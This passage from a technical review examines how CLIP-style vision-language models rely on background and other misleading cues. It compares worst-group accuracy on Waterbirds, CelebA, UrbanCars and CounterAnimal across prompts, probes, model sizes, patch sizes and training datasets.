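Zhu and colleagues also developed a probe that needs no group labels for the training images. They remove the prompt directions from the image features and train a classifier on what remains, which makes it rely more on the background. They treat the images this classifier gets wrong as a minority group. They then train the final probe to predict these estimated groups, correcting for their unequal sizes, and sum its weights within each class.

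The table gives WGA on Waterbirds. The zero-shot and contrastive-adapter results are from Zhang and Ré. Zhu and colleagues report the group-corrected probe results and the ordinary probe results for the three middle backbones.

| Backbone | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Contrastive adapter | Group-corrected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 7.9% | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 33.6% | 62.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
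| ViT-B/32 | 47.0% | 56.8% | 80.7% | 83.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.0% | 66.5% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 65.9% | 86.9% | 87.2% |

The largest backbone, ViT-L/14, has the lowest zero-shot WGA but the highest WGA with either correction, so its zero-shot result doesn't mean that its features describe birds poorly. With the group-corrected probe, the five backbones differ by only 3.7 points, so most of the differences in the zero-shot and linear-probe columns come from how the classifier weights the features. Five models that also differ in architecture and patch size are too few to establish a trend with model size.

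Using true group labels in the correction raises the ResNet-50's WGA only slightly, from 84.3% to 86.8% on Waterbirds and from 91.1% to 91.5% on CelebA. The frozen features, including those on which the linear probe scored 7.9%, therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the worst group.

When Zhang and Ré removed the contrastive part of their adapter and kept only the balancing of correct and incorrect zero-shot predictions, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 to 27 points across the five backbones. For ResNet-50 it fell to 56.3%, which is 4.5 points below the ordinary adapter's 60.8%.

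### Background bias from the web data

CLIP's training rewards any feature that helps match an image to its caption. Web photographs of ducks often show water, so the network can use water as evidence that the caption mentions a duck, and the loss does not penalize it for doing so.

Two experiments suggest that the background causes many of the zero-shot errors on Waterbirds. Rammohan and colleagues tested a ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and found an unweighted average accuracy of 73.5% and a WGA of 46.9%. When they used a small DINOv2 model to crop each image around its main object, the same CLIP network's average rose to 80.3% and its WGA to 64.5%. But cropping also enlarges the bird, which may account for some of the gain.

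*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) avoids this problem by changing the embeddings instead of the images. The study split CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings into 50 concepts and removed those associated with the background. Zero-shot WGA rose by 22.6% (presumably percentage points), and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank by 17.8%.

CLIP has difficulties beyond background bias, since the 73.5% average accuracy is below the 78% that a classifier would get by calling every bird a landbird. CLIP may match the unusual words "waterbird" and "landbird" poorly to the species in each class.

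Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, propose a more specific explanation, which is that CLIP represents a scene roughly as the sum of its object and its background. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes and measured the cosine similarity between each scene's embedding and the sum of its object and background embeddings. For ViT-B/16, the similarity was 0.91 with SigLIP 2 and 0.82 with CLIP, compared with 0.75 with ImageNet-21k pretraining and 0.66 with DINOv2. If the background is a separate term in the sum, it can push the zero-shot score towards the wrong label even when the bird is well represented.

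These similarities are weaker evidence than they look. They can be high simply because all of a model's embeddings point in roughly the same direction. If any two embeddings have a cosine similarity of $c$, the measure gives

$$\frac{2c}{\sqrt{2(1+c)}}$$

even for unrelated images, which is 0.84 when $c=0.8$. Zaazou and Thomas note that natural images occupy a narrow cone in these embedding spaces, but they do not subtract this baseline from the image results.

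The text results allow a better comparison. In CLIP ViT-B/16's text network, two single-word prompts have an average similarity of 0.61, which would give a baseline of about 0.68, but the measured value is 0.90. For BERT, a language model trained without images, the baseline is about 0.72 and the measured value is 0.79. CLIP's text network therefore seems to combine an object and a background in an unusually additive way.

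On CelebA, the misleading cue is part of the person, so cropping out the background would not remove it. *SegDebias* (2025) reports that earlier work found CLIP often uses gendered facial features, such as the eyes or nose, to predict hair colour.

### Sensitivity to prompts

A prompt can also name the group, as in "a photo of a waterbird on land". The image then gets the bird label from whichever of the four prompts is closest. If text embeddings are additive, the word "land" contributes equally to the prompts for a waterbird on land and a landbird on land, so it no longer shifts the prediction towards either bird.

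Two papers, one by Zhang and Ré and one by Zhu and colleagues, compared prompts that name only the class with prompts that also name the group. Each cell gives the WGA for class-only prompts first, then the WGA for prompts that name both.

| Dataset | Backbone | Zhang and Ré | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6% → 55.9% | 54.2% → 46.4% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7% → 27.4% | 26.5% → 25.4% |
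| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0% → 70.8% | 55.0% → 53.4% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1% → 72.4% | 27.0% → 66.9% |

The two papers' zero-shot worst-group accuracies (WGA) differ by up to 35 points for the same backbone and dataset. Zero-shot classification involves no training, so different prompt wording is the most likely cause. Naming the group in the prompt raised the ResNet-50's WGA on Waterbirds by 19 points in one paper and lowered it by 8 in the other.

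Prompt wording can change which backbone performs better. On CelebA, both papers found that ResNet-50 did better than ViT-L/14 with class-only prompts but worse with group prompts. Any claim that larger CLIP models are more or less robust in zero-shot use therefore needs to be tested with several prompts.

ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 25% and 28% with all four sets of prompts, possibly because the class names mention the backgrounds. Adding "on land" to both prompts may cancel the effect of that phrase, but "waterbird" still contains "water". Prompts that list species instead, such as gulls and warblers, could test this.

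The pretraining collection may matter more for this architecture. Rammohan and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, a different set of web images. Its WGA was about 20 points higher than the two papers' results with a prompt of the form Zhu and colleagues describe. Its attention also peaked inside the box around the bird in 81.5% of images, compared with 17.2% for OpenAI's version. But attention is an unreliable guide to zero-shot accuracy. The attention of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 peaked inside the box in only 16.6% of images, yet Zaazou and Thomas report a WGA of 51.3% for a LAION-trained model of that size, using the average of 40 prompts.

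Learning the prompt from the target data can bring back the bias that zero-shot use avoids. When Zhu and colleagues learned prompts for the ResNet-50 with ERM, leaving the image network unchanged, WGA fell from 55.0% to 35.0% on CelebA but rose from 54.2% to 61.7% on Waterbirds.

### Training with and without counterexamples

Zaazou and Thomas compared zero-shot use, linear probes and full fine-tuning on three newer backbones. They used two Waterbirds training sets, one where the background matches the bird in the usual 95% of images and one where it matches in 100%, and the same balanced test set for both.

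The researchers trained the linear probes for 30 epochs with a loss that gave the rarer class more weight. For full fine-tuning, they trained a linear layer for 5 epochs and then the whole network for 30. Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy.

| Backbone | Use | 95% matching | 100% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | zero-shot | 74.5% / 51.3% | 74.5% / 51.3% |
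| CLIP ViT-B/16 | linear probe | 79.8% / 61.6% | 62.4% / 24.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | fine-tuned | 88.8% / 72.6% | 61.7% / 23.8% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | zero-shot | 75.3% / 47.2% | 75.3% / 47.2% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | linear probe | 81.5% / 57.1% | 63.3% / 31.3% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | fine-tuned | 87.5% / 73.9% | 63.1% / 18.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | zero-shot | 72.4% / 50.9% | 72.4% / 50.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | linear probe | 83.6% / 67.4% | 63.2% / 21.9% |
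| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | fine-tuned | 86.9% / 70.3% | 59.2% / 19.4% |

When 5% of the training images are counterexamples, training on Waterbirds helps all three backbones. Fine-tuning gives the highest WGA, 19 to 27 points above zero-shot use. The gap between average accuracy and WGA also shrinks, by half for ConvNeXt and by less for the other two.

Without counterexamples, the order reverses, and every trained classifier has a WGA 16 to 32 points lower than the zero-shot classifier. Fine-tuning also does worse than a linear probe, clearly for ConvNeXt but only slightly for the other two backbones. Average accuracy drops to about 60%, which is consistent with heavy reliance on the background, since a classifier that used only the background would score 50% on this test set.

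Changing the CLIP pretraining dataset made little difference to the linear probes in this harder setting. Zaazou and Thomas tested ViT-B/16 models pretrained on four datasets, and the probes all had a worst-group accuracy between 19.6% and 22.3%.

Fine-tuning on different data can have the opposite effect. Zaazou and Thomas pasted about 5,000 birds onto random backgrounds and averaged a frozen CLIP network's embeddings of each bird across ten scenes. They then trained the network to output this average for the same bird on a new background. With the fine-tuned backbone, a linear probe trained on Waterbirds without counterexamples had a WGA of 91.8%, compared with 24.5% for the original ViT-B/16.

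The method's composite images closely resemble Waterbirds, which uses birds and scenes from the same collections, though the researchers excluded the validation and test birds. A control trained on the same composites with ordinary class labels reached 71.4%, so a large part of the gain comes from seeing the birds on random backgrounds. On natural photographs of two pairs of bird species, the method also improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original backbones.

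After this extra training, larger CLIP models still did slightly better. In a separate comparison without counterexamples in the Waterbirds training set, WGA was 90.6% for ViT-B/16, 93.7% for ViT-L/14 and 94.0% for ViT-H/14. However, retraining ViT-B/16 to remove background information reduced the share of ocean scenes it recognised from 81% to 1%.

Fine-tuning the whole network on the ordinary Waterbirds training set then sharply reduced WGA, so the researchers recommend keeping the backbone frozen. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can undo a backbone's existing robustness, because the same network did well with a linear probe before it was fine-tuned.

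*StarFT* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with a loss designed to reduce reliance on misleading cues, then tested it zero-shot on Waterbirds. The worst-group gap fell from 61.2 to 49.9 points but remained large.

### Comparison with backbones pretrained without captions

Zaazou and Thomas fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and got a WGA of 72.6%. ViT-B models pretrained on ImageNet-21k have done both worse and better, with 69.9% in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 89.3% in Ghosal and colleagues'. The CLIP model was also fine-tuned on smaller images and for far fewer epochs than Ghosal and colleagues' model, so it is unclear from these figures whether pretraining on captions or on labels gives the better backbone.

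Frozen backbones are also hard to compare. In Rammohan and colleagues' experiments, a logistic regression on DINOv2 ViT-S features reached 72.7%, above the 61.6% and 66.5% reported for linear probes on the larger CLIP ViT-B/16. The three probes were fitted in different ways, and two linear classifiers trained with ERM on identical CLIP ResNet-50 features differed by 54 points. Measuring how much of DINOv2's lead comes from its pretraining would require the same images, fitting procedure and selection rule for every backbone.

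## Model size, training data and patch size in 194 vision-language models

In July 2026, Ioannis Sarridis, Ioannis Kompatsiaris and Symeon Papadopoulos published *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, which tested 194 image-text models. Earlier CLIP comparisons each covered a handful of backbones. The 194 models are almost the whole public OpenCLIP collection and have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They span 16 families and 24 training sets, which range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs.

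The researchers tested every model zero-shot, so the wording of the prompts can affect the results, but skew in a target training set cannot. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy (WGA) on CelebA and UrbanCars.

### Two misleading cues in UrbanCars

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars to test two spurious attributes at once. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickups and vans. Each image has a car pasted in the centre of a street scene or a rural road, with a second object to its right. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep. The two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups.

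In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. With 4,000 training images per class, there are 10 images per class in which neither matches.

A network trained on this data does badly when both cues are misleading. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained with ERM had a weighted average accuracy of 98.5%. Its accuracy was 8.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 10.1 points lower when only the object was, and 61.4 points lower when both were. Its worst-group accuracy was 20.0%. Zero-shot models are not trained on this data and usually do better. The ordinary CLIP models in the survey average 53.3%.

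The test set's groups are equal in size but small. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 500 images for the test split. Every score in the survey's lists of best models is a multiple of 0.8%, which fits 125 images per group, so the 500 presumably refers to each class. With groups of that size, a WGA of 60% has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Li and colleagues also consider WGA a poor measure for this dataset because it captures only the groups in which both cues mislead. They prefer to report the three accuracy drops separately.

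### Rank correlations with size and data

Sarridis and colleagues measured each relationship with Spearman's $\rho$, the correlation between two rankings. It is 1 if larger models always score higher, and about 0 if size and score are unrelated. "Tokens" in the table are the patches a model cuts each image into.

| Factor | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
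| Training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Tokens per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models tend to perform better on ImageNet and, less reliably, on CelebA, but model size has almost no correlation with performance on UrbanCars. The correlation between performance and the amount of training data weakens much less from ImageNet to UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.68 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars.

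These figures make it possible to estimate whether size is related to WGA beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts, which the survey does not calculate. If $s$ is size, $w$ is WGA and $a$ is ImageNet accuracy, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{sw\cdot a}=\frac{\rho_{sw}-\rho_{sa}\,\rho_{wa}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sa}^2)(1-\rho_{wa}^2)}}.$$

This gives 0.03 on CelebA and −0.19 on UrbanCars for parameters, and 0.29 and 0.32 for training pairs. So among models with similar ImageNet accuracy, larger models have no advantage on CelebA and a slight disadvantage on UrbanCars, while models with more training data do somewhat better on both. But ImageNet accuracy is only a proxy for average accuracy on faces or cars. Many of the 194 models are also closely related, so the small values are less certain than the sample size suggests.

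The UrbanCars result also depends on the prompts. When the researchers repeated the test with the 80 sentence templates they had used for ImageNet, the correlation with parameter count rose from 0.05 to 0.19. For 194 independent models, a correlation of 0.19 would be statistically significant. The order of the three benchmarks stayed the same, but the claim that size becomes irrelevant on UrbanCars holds only for the original prompts.

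### Comparisons in which only size changes

A correlation across all the models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them. Sarridis and colleagues therefore picked out 11 groups of vision transformers in which all models share the same family, training set, patch size and image size. The sizes in the table, from smallest to largest, are Base (B), Large (L), Huge (H), two giant versions (g and g-opt) and bigG. CLIPA is a CLIP variant.

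| Family, training set, image side in pixels | Sizes | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B, 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 83.3, 84.4, 78.9, 87.6 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B, 224 | L, H, bigG | 84.4, 79.2, 78.9 | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B, 224 | L, H, bigG | 87.1, 84.1, 85.6 | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B, 336 | L, H, bigG | 87.1, 84.2, 85.0 | 58.4, 78.4, 58.4 |
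| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B, 256 | B, L, g-opt | 86.7, 85.5, 85.9 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B, 384 | B, L, g-opt | 86.7, 85.5, 85.8 | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI-10B, 512 | B, L | 86.7, 85.6 | 77.6, 52.0 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B, 256 | B, L | 86.6, 85.9 | 61.6, 36.8 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B, 384 | B, L | 87.4, 84.3 | 67.2, 56.8 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B, 224 | H, bigG | 83.0, 86.1 | 46.1, 52.0 |
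| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B, 378 | H, bigG | 84.4, 86.0 | 76.8, 31.2 |

Across 26 comparisons, the larger model scored on average 2.63 points higher than the smaller one on ImageNet, 0.56 lower on CelebA and 4.22 lower on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy rose with model size in 25 of the 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose in 12, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one.

The UrbanCars scores are unstable, as the LAION-2B row shows. Moving from Large to Huge raises ImageNet accuracy from 75.2% to 77.9% but lowers UrbanCars WGA by 24.0 points. WGA recovers over the next two sizes, and bigG finishes 5.6 points above Large. The apparent effect of size therefore depends on which two models are compared, since WGA rises by about 30 points from Huge to bigG.

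The 26 comparisons are not independent, because they include every pair of model sizes within each group. Six come from the LAION-2B row, and three of those involve its one low score, for Huge. The groups are not independent either, because several contain the same family and training set at different image sizes, leaving only six distinct combinations. From the smallest to the largest model, averaged over image sizes, UrbanCars scores rise by 3 to 8 points in three combinations and fall by 18 to 21 in the other three. The mean change is −7.0 points with a standard error of 5.6, which is no sign of a benefit from scaling but is too uncertain to establish harm.

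On CelebA, the positive correlation of 0.48 and the slightly negative matched effect are compatible. Across the whole collection, larger models tend to have more training data, since few developers train a very large model on a small dataset. Models trained on the smallest datasets have an average CelebA WGA of 41% to 44%, which produces much of the upward trend. The matched groups hold the data fixed, and all their models were trained on at least a billion pairs. Their scores all lie between 78.9% and 87.6%, which leaves little variation for size to explain. None of the groups includes a model smaller than Base, so they can't show whether enlarging a very small model would help. The average loss of 0.56 points corresponds to misclassifying one more of the 180 blond men in the test set.

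### Conflicting cues and a shifted threshold

To find out why size stops helping, Sarridis and colleagues computed the correlations separately for different kinds of UrbanCars image.

| Images | Correlation with parameters | Correlation with training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| both cues match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| only the background misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| only the object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
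| both mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They conclude that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps when the context agrees with the car and fails when it doesn't. The fall in correlation from 0.52 to 0.16 fits that account, but 0.16 is still positive, so larger models do slightly better even when both cues mislead. A misleading background alone barely changes the correlation, though it should have lowered it if larger models exploited context in general.

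Every row in the table is also higher than 0.05, the WGA over all eight groups. The last row would be 0.05 if the worst group were always one in which both cues mislead and each row gave the lower accuracy of the two car types. So either the worst group is often one in which the cues don't both mislead, or the rows pool the two car types and hide a difference between them. In both cases, something other than the two cues contributes to a low WGA.

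A likely cause is the threshold between the classes. Suppose each image's score is its similarity to the urban prompts minus its similarity to the country prompts, and scores average +1 for urban cars and −1 for country cars, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Accuracy is then 84% for both classes. If a different text network adds 0.75 to every score, accuracy rises to 96% for urban cars and drops to 60% for country cars. The worse class loses 24 points, as much as the LAION-2B model lost between Large and Huge, even though the scores separate the two classes exactly as well as before.

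The survey's prompts make such shifts plausible. The researchers avoided the words "urban" and "country", which would have brought the background into the prompt, and instead used "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. But 42 of the 68 country car models listed in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* are vans or SUVs other than Jeeps, which none of the prompts name. A network that matches a small SUV to "compact car" misclassifies it on any background.

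*From What to How* (2025) provides indirect support, because it measured CLIP models with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It collected images that a model confuses with an ImageNet class because of an accompanying feature, and tested how well each CLIP model ranked real members of the class above them. Larger models consistently did better.

### Smaller patches and larger images

A model with patch size $p$ and image side $r$ divides the image into $(r/p)^2$ patches. A 224-pixel image has 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide, or 49 if each is 32 pixels wide. UrbanCars scales the car to half the side of the image and the second object to a quarter. The box around the car covers about 49 small patches or 12 large ones, and the box around the object covers about 12 or 3. A larger share of the large patches therefore contain both car and background.

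In seven matched pairs of Base models, changing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered UrbanCars WGA by an average of 6.8 points and ImageNet accuracy by 3.8, but raised CelebA WGA by 1.6. The change on UrbanCars ranged from a loss of 21.6 points with OpenAI's training data to a gain of 9.2 with DataComp-1B.

The DataComp-1B pair probably does not isolate the effect of patch size, because it is the only pair in which larger patches improved ImageNet accuracy. OpenCLIP distributes a second DataComp model with 16-pixel patches, trained on a subset of only 140 million image-text pairs, and including it in the average would explain the reversal. Without the DataComp-1B pair, the average loss on UrbanCars is 9.5 points. The patch-size result is better supported than the model-size result because larger patches lowered accuracy in six of the seven pairs, though two of those six lost only 1.2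 points.

Patch size matters little on CelebA, possibly because the face fills most of the picture, so hair covers many patches at either size.

Enlarging the input image had a weaker effect. Over 25 matched comparisons, it added 3.39 points on UrbanCars and 1.73 on ImageNet, and subtracted 0.33 on CelebA. The benefit on UrbanCars more likely comes from spreading the car over more patches than from extra spatial detail, which Sarridis and colleagues suggest helps a model resist misleading scenes. UrbanCars backgrounds are only 256 pixels wide, so enlarging them to 384 or 512 pixels adds no detail. Rammohan and colleagues similarly spread the bird over more patches when they gave DINOv2 enlarged Waterbirds images. The gains are also inconsistent, averaging 9.8 points from 256 to 384 pixels and zero from 224 to 384.

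### Quantity and curation of the training data

The training sets differ in how their makers selected the image-caption pairs. CommonPool is an unfiltered web collection. DataComp filters such a pool with an existing CLIP model, keeping pairs whose picture and caption the model rates as similar. DFN uses a separately trained network to score the pairs, and MetaCLIP balances them by topic. Each figure below is an average over all the models trained on one training set.

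| Training set | Filtered | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-13M | no | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool-128M | no | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool-1B | no | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | no | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| DataComp-1B | yes | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |

UrbanCars WGA rises steeply with training-set size up to a billion pairs and then stops rising. The models trained on 13 million pairs classify only 3.8% of ImageNet images correctly, so their low WGA is weak evidence of how they handle misleading cues. Among the 16 listed sets with at least 400 million pairs, the rank correlation between size and average UrbanCars WGA is still about 0.4, but with 16 points that could be chance. Part of the overall correlation of 0.41 therefore comes from comparing adequate training sets with very small ones.

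The survey's figure of up to 25 points for curation is the difference between two averages, 78.7% for DFNDR-2B and 54.1% for CommonCrawl-2.5B. The researchers attribute the whole gap to curation, but the two datasets were used for different models. DFNDR-2B was used for MobileCLIP2, a family of compact networks whose averages are almost identical to the dataset's. It also adds dataset reinforcement to DFN's filtering. DFN-2B, which has the filtering without the reinforcement, averages 62.8%, only 8.7 points above CommonCrawl-2.5B and 0.6 above the loosely filtered LAION-2B. The curated MetaCLIP2-2.5B averages 49.7%, below CommonCrawl-2.5B.

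Models trained on filtered DataComp-1B and unfiltered CommonPool-1B tie at 62.0% on UrbanCars but differ by 28.4 points on CelebA. If filtering reduced reliance on misleading cues in general, it should have helped on both. The CommonPool-1B models also score 23 points lower on ImageNet, which suggests that they are weaker overall, whether because of their data or their smaller size. The CelebA gap therefore can't be attributed to filtering alone. Sarridis and colleagues report that curated and larger training sets tended to do better in seven groups of models where only the training set varied. However, they plot those results without listing the scores, and the spread within a dataset is often wide.

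### The highest-scoring models

The best model on both bias benchmarks was SO400M, a SigLIP transformer, at 384 pixels. It scored 89.2% on CelebA, 86.4% on UrbanCars and 83.1% on ImageNet. A Huge CLIP model trained on DFN-5B came close on CelebA (87.0%) and UrbanCars (84.8%) and scored slightly higher on ImageNet (83.4%). Among the models that no other model beat on all three benchmarks, the largest has 1.87 billion parameters, about half as many as the largest model in the survey.

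ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. A bigG model trained on MetaCLIP2 scored 83.0% on ImageNet, nearly the same as SO400M, but only 31.2% on UrbanCars. Six models ranked in the top 20 on both bias benchmarks, including a Base-sized SigLIP 2 that scored 83.2% on UrbanCars. The best model family depended on the benchmark, with MobileCLIP2 leading on UrbanCars with an average of 80.1% and SigLIP leading on CelebA with 87.0%.

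The exact order of the top models means little. A version of SO400M that takes images six pixels smaller scored 81.6% on UrbanCars instead of 86.4%, a difference of six cars. Choosing the best of 194 models on such small groups also favours models that scored well by chance. SO400M's 89.2% on CelebA does not correspond to a whole number of the 180 blond men in the test set, so its worst group was a different one. That fits the earlier finding that zero-shot classifiers often label non-blond people as blond.

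### Animals photographed on unusual backgrounds

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about model size and a less favourable one about data quantity. They built their test set, CounterAnimal, in four steps from natural photographs, whereas UrbanCars and Waterbirds use pasted images.

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each of many ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
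2. They removed unclear and wrongly labelled photographs.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph, for example as snow, grass or water.
4. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and kept animals whose accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

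The resulting dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to help choose the photographs, so they left its architecture and training set out of their comparisons of scale. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

The LAION-2B models tested on CounterAnimal overlap with the survey's, so the two benchmarks can be compared. CounterAnimal accuracy is averaged over animals, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers.

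| LAION-2B model | Easy | Hard | Drop | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 67.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 78.4% |

Accuracy on hard backgrounds rises at every step. ViT-H/14 beats ViT-L/14 by 6.9 points there but trails it by 24.0 on UrbanCars. Its low UrbanCars score must therefore come from something particular to the cars, the second object or the prompts, rather than from a general weakness with backgrounds. CounterAnimal is also a steadier measure because it averages over 45 animals and thousands of photographs, while UrbanCars WGA depends on whichever group of 125 images does worst. These differences in task and measure can explain much of the disagreement about size, so neither set of results has to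 be wrong.

Better accuracy on the easy photographs would predict most of the gain from model size on CounterAnimal. On the logit scale, the gap between easy and hard accuracy is 0.88 for ViT-B/16 and 0.75 for bigG. If the gap had stayed at 0.88, bigG would have scored 74.6% on the hard photographs instead of 77.0%. So about 2.4 points of its 23.8-point lead over ViT-B/16 count as effective robustness. Wang and colleagues, who fitted their line to all the CLIP models, also found that larger models gained effective robustness.

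The researchers compared training sets of 400 million or more image-text pairs. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has five times as many pairs, raised accuracy on hard backgrounds by only 1.0 point for ViT-B/16 and 3.0 points for ViT-L/14. OpenAI's 400 million pairs gave better results than LAION-2B for both networks. The researchers conclude that more data alone does not remove the bias, whereas the survey calls data size one of the most reliable predictors of worst-group accuracy.

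The range of sizes explains most of this difference. The survey's clearest gains occur below a billion pairs, and an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper shows the same pattern. A ViT-B/16 trained on 140 million DataComp pairs scored 44.1% on hard backgrounds, compared with 64.2% for one trained on the full set, although the model trained on less data was also trained for much less time. Their main measure, the drop in accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds, can hide such gains. A ViT-B/32 trained on 14 million pairs drops 14.3 points, compared with 22.2 for the fully trained version, only because it recognises so few animals on any background.

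Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why more data of the same kind may not help. In their linear model of CLIP, the animal contributes a signal with mean $y=\pm1$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The background contributes one with mean $\mu a$ and variance $\tau^2$, where $a=\pm1$ equals $y$ with a probability $p$ close to 1. After training on many pairs, the error on images with a mismatched background is at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and

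$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\tau^2}}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\tau=0.5$, $\mu=2$ and $p$ almost 1, $\kappa$ is −0.4 and the error is at least 66%. $\kappa$ does not depend on the number of training pairs, so adding pairs with the same correlation does not change the bound. The theorem assumes that the background signal is stronger than the animal signal, and it does not cover the effect of a larger network.

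Li and colleagues found a naturally occurring association that persisted in a larger model trained on a larger web dataset. Many photographs of cartons in both ImageNet and LAION carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 12 points for a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M and by 16 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B.

The results on data quality are more consistent for CounterAnimal than for UrbanCars. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on hard backgrounds was 66.3% for LAION-2B, 79.9% for DataComp-1B and 80.6% for DFN-2B. Most of the gain again accompanies higher overall accuracy. If the logit gap had stayed at LAION-2B's value, the two filtered sets would have scored 78.0% and 80.7%. DataComp-1B therefore does about 2 points better than its accuracy on easy backgrounds predicts, and DFN-2B does no better than predicted.

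Among models with equal accuracy on the easy photographs, those trained on ImageNet did even better on the hard ones. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and one trained on DFN-2B both scored 85.0% on the easy photographs, but the ImageNet model scored 75.0% on the hard ones and the DFN-2B model 70.6%. The comparison is biased against CLIP, because a CLIP model's mistakes determined which backgrounds counted as hard. The drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs also depends on the choice of prompt. When Wang and colleagues averaged 80 prompts instead of using one, the drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the model used to select the photographs.
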